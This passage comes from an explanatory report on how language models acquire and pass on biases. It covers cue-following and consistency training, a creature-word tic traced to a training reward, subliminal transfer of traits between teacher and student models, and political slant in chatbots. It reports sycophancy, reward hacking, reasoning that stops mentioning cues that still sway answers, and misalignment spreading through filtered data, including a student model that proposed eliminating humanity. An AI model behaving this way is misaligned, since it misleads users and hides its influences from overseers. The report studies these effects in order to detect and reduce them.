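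Tuning did make the mechanism active in conversation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In a chat format, the tuned model then followed cues at least as often as a version that other developers had tuned on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of computer code had nearly the same effect. The final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. This stage rewards answers that a program can check, so raters' preference for agreement doesn't explain that increase either.

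Tuning can therefore create an expressed bias without creating the mechanism behind it. Here, harmless examples gave an inherited mechanism a way to affect the assistant's answers, without anyone having to teach the model to agree. This is the opposite of what Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe, where alignment training hides a bias that remains inside the model. A developer who checks only whether tuning has removed the base model's known biases would miss this kind of bias.

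Larger models may be less vulnerable to social pressure. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters under 13 kinds of social pressure. In their analysis, a model switches to a false answer when the push from the user exceeds its margin, which is its initial preference for the true answer. Both are measured in log-odds. A model that gives the true answer 90% of the time has a margin of log(90/10) = 2.2, so a push of 1.5 does not change its answer. A model that gives the true answer 70% of the time has a margin of 0.85, so the same push makes it switch.

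Tuning mainly widened this margin. Large tuned models usually resisted pressure better than their base versions, though tuning could make small models less resistant. On average across all the models, they switched answers 55% of the time when an expert endorsed the wrong one, and 17% of the time when a very unsure user guessed it.

### Training a model to ignore hints

Consistency training is meant to stop models from following cues. Developers have a model answer a question without a cue, then train it to respond the same way when the cue is present. They don't need to know the correct answer, because the training target is the model's own response without the cue. The simplest version is an output fix, though some versions match the model's activations or attention instead of its words.

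*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of consistency training on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The training used 1,213 questions that began with a user's guess. On new questions with this kind of cue, all four versions made the models switch to a wrong guess less often. They removed between about half and more than three quarters of these switches on Gemma, and one version removed nearly all of them on Llama. The four versions had less effect on other kinds of cue.

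However, the models had learned to discount correct guesses about as much as wrong ones. That may be acceptable in an exam, but a user who corrects a chatbot is often right, and a model that ignores the correction will repeat its mistake. The researchers tried giving the simplest version training targets that depended on whether the guess was correct, but this mostly weakened the fix.

How well the fix worked also depended on where the guess appeared in the prompt. When the guess came at the end instead of the beginning, the versions that match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of its effect. Training the simplest version with guesses in several places made it work for guesses at the end too, although on Llama this halved the benefit for guesses at the beginning.

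Consistency training reduced the influence of cues on the models' answers, but cues still acted through the same attention heads. Resetting those heads corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, compared with at most 12% for random heads.

Consistency training can also make a cue's remaining influence harder to notice. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can sometimes see there that a cue affected them. The simplest version of consistency training teaches a model to reproduce its whole response to the question without the cue, and that response never mentions one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that on questions where the cue still changed the answer, the two models they tested mentioned it much less often after this training.

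Their alternative rewards a model for choosing the cued option equally often with and without the cue, and places no constraint on the rest of the response. It was at least as effective at reducing how often models followed new kinds of cue. The models also largely continued to mention the cues, though one of them less often mentioned the cue it had been trained on.

Using the model's own answers as training targets is also risky. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of several faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The two kinds that train on questions with and without a cue cut reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task) by 55 and 49 percentage points, but raised sycophancy by an average of 19 and 10 points. The 10-point rise is less certain, because sycophancy fell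 in 7 of the 20 runs behind that average.

The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' sums and did so even when the sums were wrong, so their own answers often contained the fault the training was supposed to remove. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking decreased because it takes many different forms and is easily disrupted, while agreeing with the user is a single, simple behavior that works almost everywhere.

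In a comparison of Llama models with the sycophancy fault, consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 points in those that started from a base model but left it almost unchanged in those that started from a tuned assistant. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards.

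## ChatGPT's goblins: a small reward error that spread across models

Developers can retest a model for sycophancy because they already know to look for it, but OpenAI did not know to look for goblins, gremlins and other creatures when ChatGPT began to mention them in conversations about law, software and slide shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had used in training. The habit counts as bias, though a mostly harmless one, because the users' questions gave the model no reason to mention these creatures.

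OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the new model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was very worried.

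A few months later, the habit became obvious in GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported three goblins in four messages, including a warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Android Authority, a technology news site, put the increase between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at nearly 40-fold. The newsletter FutureParty, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a rise of 3,881%, but only for people using ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. A 3,881% rise brings the total to 39.8 times the earlier level, so these are probably the same figure, and it probably covers only a small part of ChatGPT's traffic.

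### The clue in the "Nerdy" personality

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for "Nerdy" asked for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is

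(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Suppose that 10,000 responses contained 300 mentions of goblins. The 250 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 800 per 1,000 responses. The other 9,750 would contain 100, or about 10 per 1,000.

OpenAI reasoned that if the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, goblins would have appeared more evenly across conversations, because the web text that the base model learns from affects all of them. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, because the internet could still have supplied the vocabulary. The personality's instructions could also be the explanation, since a model told to be playful might mention goblins more often even if no reward had ever favored them.

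The uneven spread therefore helped OpenAI decide where to look but didn't establish the cause. Goblins also became more common from one model to the next, which was more suspicious. The increase suggested that something in training was amplifying them, most likely the part that teaches a model to follow personality instructions.

To check, OpenAI used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Comparing outputs within a task matters because a request for a funny story may produce both more creatures and higher scores than a request for a tax summary. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

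If mentioning creatures had not affected the reward, the figure should have been around half. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plain word, leave the rest unchanged and score the output again, as with the village and city essays. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this.

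It also doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI published its explanation, collected several guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of human raters liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their preference. OpenAI confirmed the exaggeration but didn't mention raters. The company had meant to reward a playful style and had "unknowingly" given high rewards to metaphors with creatures, so the bias was inherited.

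### How goblins reached ordinary conversations

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To find out whether the habit was spreading anyway, it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, in samples with and without the instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

The same proportional increase can add very different amounts. If the Nerdy rate quadrupled from 200 to 800 goblins per 1,000 responses, the ordinary rate might have quadrupled from 2.6 to about 10, and most users would still rarely see one.

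The habit could spread because the same weights produce every answer. Training that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy instructions changes weights that the model also uses when those instructions are absent. The reward never scored ordinary conversations, so it didn't discourage goblins there. *the goblins are the paperclips* points out that a reward and shared weights are enough to cause this, without any plan or intention in the model.

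Mentions of goblins could also spread from one model to the next, because developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as example answers. Suppose that one output in 1,000 mentions a goblin. By the tuning formula for reward models, with β at 1, a reward advantage of 0.7 roughly doubles the frequency of a rare word, so training raises the rate to two in 1,000. If the next model learns from those outputs, it starts at two, and the same reward raises it to four. After five rounds, the rate is 32 in 1,000. Without the reuse, each model would start at one and finish at two.

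A model can learn a word by imitating example answers that contain it, even if no reward favors the word. OpenAI searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also turned out to be tics, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

OpenAI hasn't published how much each route contributed. The parallel rise during training is good evidence that the habit spread through shared weights. The evidence for reuse is weaker, because finding goblins in the training examples doesn't show how many of GPT-5.5's goblins came from them. Training a copy of the model without those examples would measure their effect, but OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment.

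### What OpenAI changed

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. If its users then got ordinary responses, the shares above imply that mentions of "goblin" should have fallen by about two thirds. OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. But retiring a personality doesn't change a model's weights, so the model kept mentioning goblins in ordinary conversations.

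OpenAI also addressed the source of the habit for future training by removing the reward that favored creatures and filtering out training data that contained creature words. If left in place, either the reward or the old examples could have taught new models the habit.

But a filter that removes every answer containing "troll" will remove good answers about Norwegian folklore, much as the word lists described earlier removed ordinary sentences about transgender people. It also misses any word that nobody thought to list.

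Both fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. In GPT-5.5, the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality that had produced it. The model never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses.

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the Codex system prompt to suppress them. Willison (2026) reproduced the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It appears twice in the prompt, which is more than 3,500 words long, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"*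 (2026).

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, who inferred from the instruction that GPT-5.5 "would otherwise mention goblins a lot", since developers usually keep such prompts short. Arena, a site where people compare models, had evidence for this because it added no instruction about creatures and could see the habit in its own traffic. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want the creatures back. The instruction had changed what GPT-5.5 wrote in Codex but had not removed its tendency to write about goblins.

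The ban also didn't stop goblins in ChatGPT itself. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) describes a conversation in early May in which ChatGPT began mentioning them during work on a presentation. The article lists eight examples, including a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie". All eight came from that one long conversation, in which a model may repeat its earlier jokes, so they don't show how common the problem was. The writer added a ban to the personal instructions that ChatGPT lets users write.

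Besides the ban, OpenAI changed the reward and the data, which was meant to fix later models, but some critics treated the ban as its whole response. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes Andy Berman, chief executive of the software company Runlayer, who described the fix as a system prompt that forbids the word. That description is fair for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the reward and data changes worked, because OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5 and there seem to be no published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

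The delay is a better reason to criticize OpenAI. It saw the first rise in November but didn't trace it to the reward until after GPT-5.4, when it was already training GPT-5.5. An earlier audit of the reward might have kept the habit out of that model.

### Biases that are harder to count

The goblin bias is unusually easy to find because the word is rare and memorable, seldom belongs in the answer, and can be counted with a simple text search. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that most side effects of a reward will be harder to see, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools, how confident it is or how it interprets an ambiguous question, and that these are probably much more common than the ones people notice. That is plausible, but the goblins can't show it, since they are a single case that became known because it was easy to spot.

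Even this habit did not show up in some tests. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of trying to draw goblins out of GPT models with short questions. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also never mentioned a goblin when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. *Goblin Mode* took these results as evidence against a side effect of training on human feedback, but OpenAI then traced the habit to a training reward. GPT-5.5 used goblins mainly as metaphors, which short, direct questions rarely prompt. One user who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humor, and then praised a goblin joke, got goblins in every other reply.

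Counting words can also distract from a broader problem. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because they were a measurable part of that behavior. OpenAI didn't report whether the overfamiliarity itself declined. Removing creature words from the training data could leave a model just as overfamiliar in other ways.

A word can also become more common for reasons other than a faulty reward. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that models swear mostly when stuck on a task. If so, filtering out swear words would hide a useful sign of trouble without helping the models finish their work.

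Some biases may not show up as a particular word that developers can count. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's hidden preference passed to another model through the judge's scores, even though the preference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in those scores.

OpenAI's method of comparing rewards for different outputs on the same task would work for any property that someone can label, such as flattery or a political slant, but someone has to suspect the property first. Users and employees suspected a problem with goblins because a single strange metaphor was enough to make them wonder. If a reward instead made a chatbot slightly less encouraging to people who write in a certain dialect, each of them would see only their own conversations, where nothing would look strange.

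## Models trained on other models' outputs: traits that survive filtering

OpenAI could filter goblins out of its training data because it knew which words to look for. Filtering by word doesn't work when a model's outputs pass on a trait without mentioning it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a preference for owls can pass from one language model to another through lists of numbers.

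### Owls in lists of numbers

The researchers gave the teacher, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a system prompt saying that it loved owls, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only answers in a strict format, such as "(285, 574, 384)", which excluded any words. Then they fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on these answers.

The student's preference for owls rose by 48 percentage points in the original experiment, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). The method also worked for other animals and for trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favorite named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't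 produce the preference by itself.

Preferences also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. So did misalignment, here a general tendency to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and in the maths experiment they kept only solutions that were correct and harmless. Students of misaligned teachers still became misaligned, while control students did not. One student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

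Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references to the traits, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at matching them to a trait. Better evidence is that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of that model but not to Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained ordinary hints about the preference, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too.

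### Why copying numbers can change a preference

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a trait can pass from a teacher to a student through unrelated training data. The model's number output is a + b and its liking for owls is b. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. The student now gives the same number as the teacher, and its liking for owls has risen to 0.5, although none of its training examples concerned owls.

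In a different model, the liking for owls might equal a − b. The same training would bring both weights to 0.5, but the liking would stay at 0.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the general argument. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. The teacher's outputs on the student's training prompts then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. One training step changes the student's weights in proportion to their effect on this difference:

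student's step ∝ JᵀJΔ

Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the step by Δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever training the teacher changed its outputs on these prompts, whatever the prompts are about.

As Zhang and Chen point out, this covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a whole training run in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs that had no meaning. They trained the teacher to read digits, then trained a student that started from the same weights only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then read digits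 with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

At each training step, the researchers compared the change that would copy the teacher with the change that would improve digit reading. The two were nearly unrelated, but they agreed slightly on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed from each step the part that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. The slight agreement had therefore been enough to teach the student to read digits, because it continued through most of the training.

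A trait doesn't always pass to the student, even when teacher and student share starting weights. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students only on its outputs for digits. In convolutional networks, which are often used for images, almost none of the confusion passed, because the weight changes that caused it barely affected the digit outputs.

Traits can sometimes pass between models with different starting weights. The 2025 preprint said that both models must share a base model. The version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens this to models that are the same "or behaviourally matched". According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, the new version includes digit networks in which a trait passed between different starting weights. The proof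 doesn't cover this case, and digit networks are far simpler than a chatbot.

### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Developers rarely train chatbots on lists of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a word filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

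These students chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did, and eagles 11 points more often. The increases for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the increase for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies". Training on these paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points, and a similar test with eagles produced a rise of 13 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. A check found that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the insult in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases.

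Adding text that argues against a bias may therefore fail to cancel it. But paraphrasing is a mechanical task, and even the neutral teacher's insults didn't make students like dolphins less. Text that argued more forcefully against the preference might have worked better. The researchers also didn't have human judges check the paraphrases.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, distinguished several things that "the same model" can mean. They used small open models whose developers had released versions that differed in their starting weights or in the order of their training text. The table shows how often a student trained on the teacher's numbers had a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical increase in those cases.

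| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

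Tang and colleagues also found that how often each number appears carries part of the preference. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only these frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

Traits seem to transfer better between model families through natural text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* used filtered text that still contained faint associations with its targets, such as Catholicism. A commenter objected to calling this subliminal learning and preferred "subtle generalization", since a different model can pick up such associations from the meaning of the text. A better filter might remove these associations, but it can't remove a pattern that only a related model responds to.

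The effect also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the model's own. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the effect can also disappear when the system prompt differs between training and testing.

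### Stereotypes in synthetic data

Most tests have used preferences for animals, such as a love of owls, which are much simpler than social or political biases. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, used models that process images to test something somewhat closer to such a bias. They trained teachers to prefer faces with a certain feature, such as a beard or headwear, then had them write numbers based on how many shapes were in a picture. Students trained on those numbers acquired some of the preference. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that stereotypes about race, religion, gender and poverty can also pass through filtered data, though the researchers had deliberately put them into the teacher.

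Biases that nobody planted can pass through the visible content of synthetic data. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls this "bias inheritance" and studies it for gender and cultural biases. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on professional biographies it had written itself. They then measured how much the model's accuracy at recognising a person's profession differed between men and women.

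When the model continued the openings of real biographies, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the first round, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the growing bias. By the fifth round, the test score had fallen sharply. In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model was also worse at recognising professions. Repeated training on synthetic text can therefore increase a stereotype, but not always steadily.

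It is less clear how much inherited bias passes through the hidden route. In the owl, paraphrase and face experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait. A prompt telling a model to think about owls all the time is probably a stronger influence than a slight prejudice against a dialect. The hidden route also works best between models with the same base, which already share that base's biases, so it matters most for biases the teacher acquired later, such as one from a faulty reward.

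### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

A developer who knows the trait can look for it inside the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the activations carried a preference for cats, and that ablating it removed nearly all of the effect. But finding such a direction usually requires knowing in advance what the trait involves.

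Egan and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. The researchers fine-tune separate copies of the base model on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task, and record how each copy's weights change. The teacher's trait should add about the same amount to the weight change every time, while the contribution from useful skills should vary with the task. The method therefore favors directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance. If a skill adds 5 units on average with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5/4, or 1.25. A trait that adds only 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a ratio of 1/0.01, or 100.

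The researchers tried this on Qwen2.5 with ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the model trained on that task. This suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of task performance. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, which could reveal the trait to a developer.

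The method always returns some direction, so a developer has to check whether that direction represents a trait. The researchers tested the method only on animal preferences in one model, using the same system prompt for every task. It might miss a bias that appears only in certain contexts, such as a penalty for one dialect.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that best predicts the teacher model's data. With number sequences from Qwen2.5, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the teacher's preferred animal. The method also identified the animal in some datasets that had not changed the student's preference, so detecting a trait in data doesn't prove that a student will acquire it.

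### Checking the teacher as well as its text

Filtering training data is an output fix, because it changes the teacher's text but not the teacher. It is still useful, since ordinary synthetic data often contains explicit stereotypes that a filter can catch. But in some kinds of training, the teacher writes no text to filter. Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text and learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the student wrote the answers and the judge supplied only scores.

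A record of where training data came from would help a developer fix the problem at its source. The record could list the model that wrote each dataset, that model's base, and the prompts and rewards that shaped it. A developer who later found a bias in the teacher could then identify all the affected data, correct or replace the teacher, and generate the data again. Using a teacher from a different model family than the student would also weaken the hidden transfer of traits, though the student could still learn bias from openly biased text.

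Testing the teacher model directly can reveal a bias that isn't visible in the data it generates. Suppose the school trains a new essay marker on the old marker's feedback on arithmetic homework, after deleting every mention of villages. Someone reading the feedback would see no sign of the bias, but giving the old marker the paired village and city essays would reveal the half-point penalty.

However, such a test doesn't fully predict what the student model will acquire. Tang and colleagues trained some teacher models on documents that stated a preference at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups were about equally biased, but the first group passed on much less of the preference. The school should therefore give the paired essays to the new marker too.

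## The political slant of chatbots: where it comes from and what neutrality training changes

The village and city essays make a good test because they should clearly get the same mark. Political questions rarely have an answer that everyone would accept as unbiased, so a chatbot's political slant is harder to measure. It is also harder to trace, because it may come from the model's training text, the people who tuned it, the language of the question or stored information about the user.

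### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked secret US surveillance documents. They then showed the model its own description in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They chose this method over asking for opinions directly because small changes in wording can change a model's reply. They did this for 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as the model supported.

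The researchers also labelled each figure with political causes, such as environmentalism or support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each cause. Western models were relatively favorable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were relatively favorable to supporters of Russia and of nationalisation. Chinese models were more critical of people China treats as dissidents, Dolan (2026) reported in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* when the study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

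The sharpest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher. But the two groups differed in both developer and language, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

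Other comparisons in the study partly separate the effect of language from differences between models. The same model gave different ratings in different languages, so language has an effect of its own. But American models also differed from one another when they all answered in English, which language can't explain. Google's Gemini favored figures with progressive values, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favored those who stressed national sovereignty.

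Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify what caused these differences, since most developers publish too little about how they build their models. The developers' own views are one possible cause. Gemini and Grok fit their companies' reputations, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which few people would have predicted from those companies' reputations. Developers also choose their training text, so two companies could get different models without either of them teaching a political view. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some differences may lie in how it read the text rather than how it wrote it.

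### State media in the training text

A model can also pick up a government's views when its developer doesn't intend to promote them. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied how this happens with China in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is only 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 24% had matches.

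Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised distinctive phrases from state media. Given the first half of each phrase, the models completed 3–10% of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases from the general web.

To find out whether state media changes a model's answers, the researchers used it to further train Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

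That spread means some of the differences between countries may be unintended. A Chinese company that trains on more Chinese text could end up with a model that judges politicians differently even in English. But the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, because documents used in a final burst of training may influence a model more than the same documents scattered through a huge body of text.

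The researchers then compared how commercial American models answered the same questions in Chinese and English. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, gives the details for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

Nine bilingual annotators judged which version of each answer was kinder to the country being asked about. They chose the Chinese version 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries. The second figure is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the models weren't simply more polite in Chinese.

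The pattern also appeared outside China. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models were more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favorable than its English ones 75% of the time for countries with the most restricted media, and 54% of the time for those with the freest. This part of the study found a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways.

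OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to want their models to praise the Chinese government, yet the models' answers in Chinese are closer to the local media than to the developers' own views. Governments shaped those media on purpose, but the developers inherited the resulting bias.

### The same models before and after tuning

If the training text fully explained the slant, a base model should already have it. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this by comparing seven small open base models with their tuned versions. Three pairs came from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

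The researchers described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, swapped the order of the countries and varied which one was the aggressor, so that a habit of picking the first name wouldn't count as a preference. The score is

log P(China) − log P(other country)

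where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A score of 0 means no preference.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, close to neutral. The tuned version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. It favored China most strongly over Japan and the United States, and much less strongly over Indonesia and Venezuela. Tuning moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models toward it.

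Six of the seven models moved in the same direction, but this is weak evidence of a general shift. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but much of the total shift came from Qwen, the only model that ended up clearly favoring China.

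The title also claims more than the experiment can show. Tuning uses data too, including example answers that other models may have written, so a shift during tuning doesn't prove that human raters caused it. Bladon and Bent accept that the base models may have preferences that their questions didn't bring out. Gupta and colleagues found that base models followed hints in plain text but hardly at all in a chat layout, which shows how easily questions can miss a preference.

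Their results are also consistent with some of the slant coming from the training text. When the researchers presented the incidents in Chinese, all seven base models became more favorable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81. Most of these shifts are small, but they go in the direction we would expect from Waight and colleagues' findings. The training text and tuning therefore probably both contribute, with tuning having a much larger effect in Qwen.

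### The Washington Post's 30-word test

American debates about chatbots are mostly about left and right. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) reports a test of six models by *The Washington Post*. The newspaper used questions from an earlier study, in which researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models (Stanford GSB). The Post asked for answers of no more than 30 words, with no personalization. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

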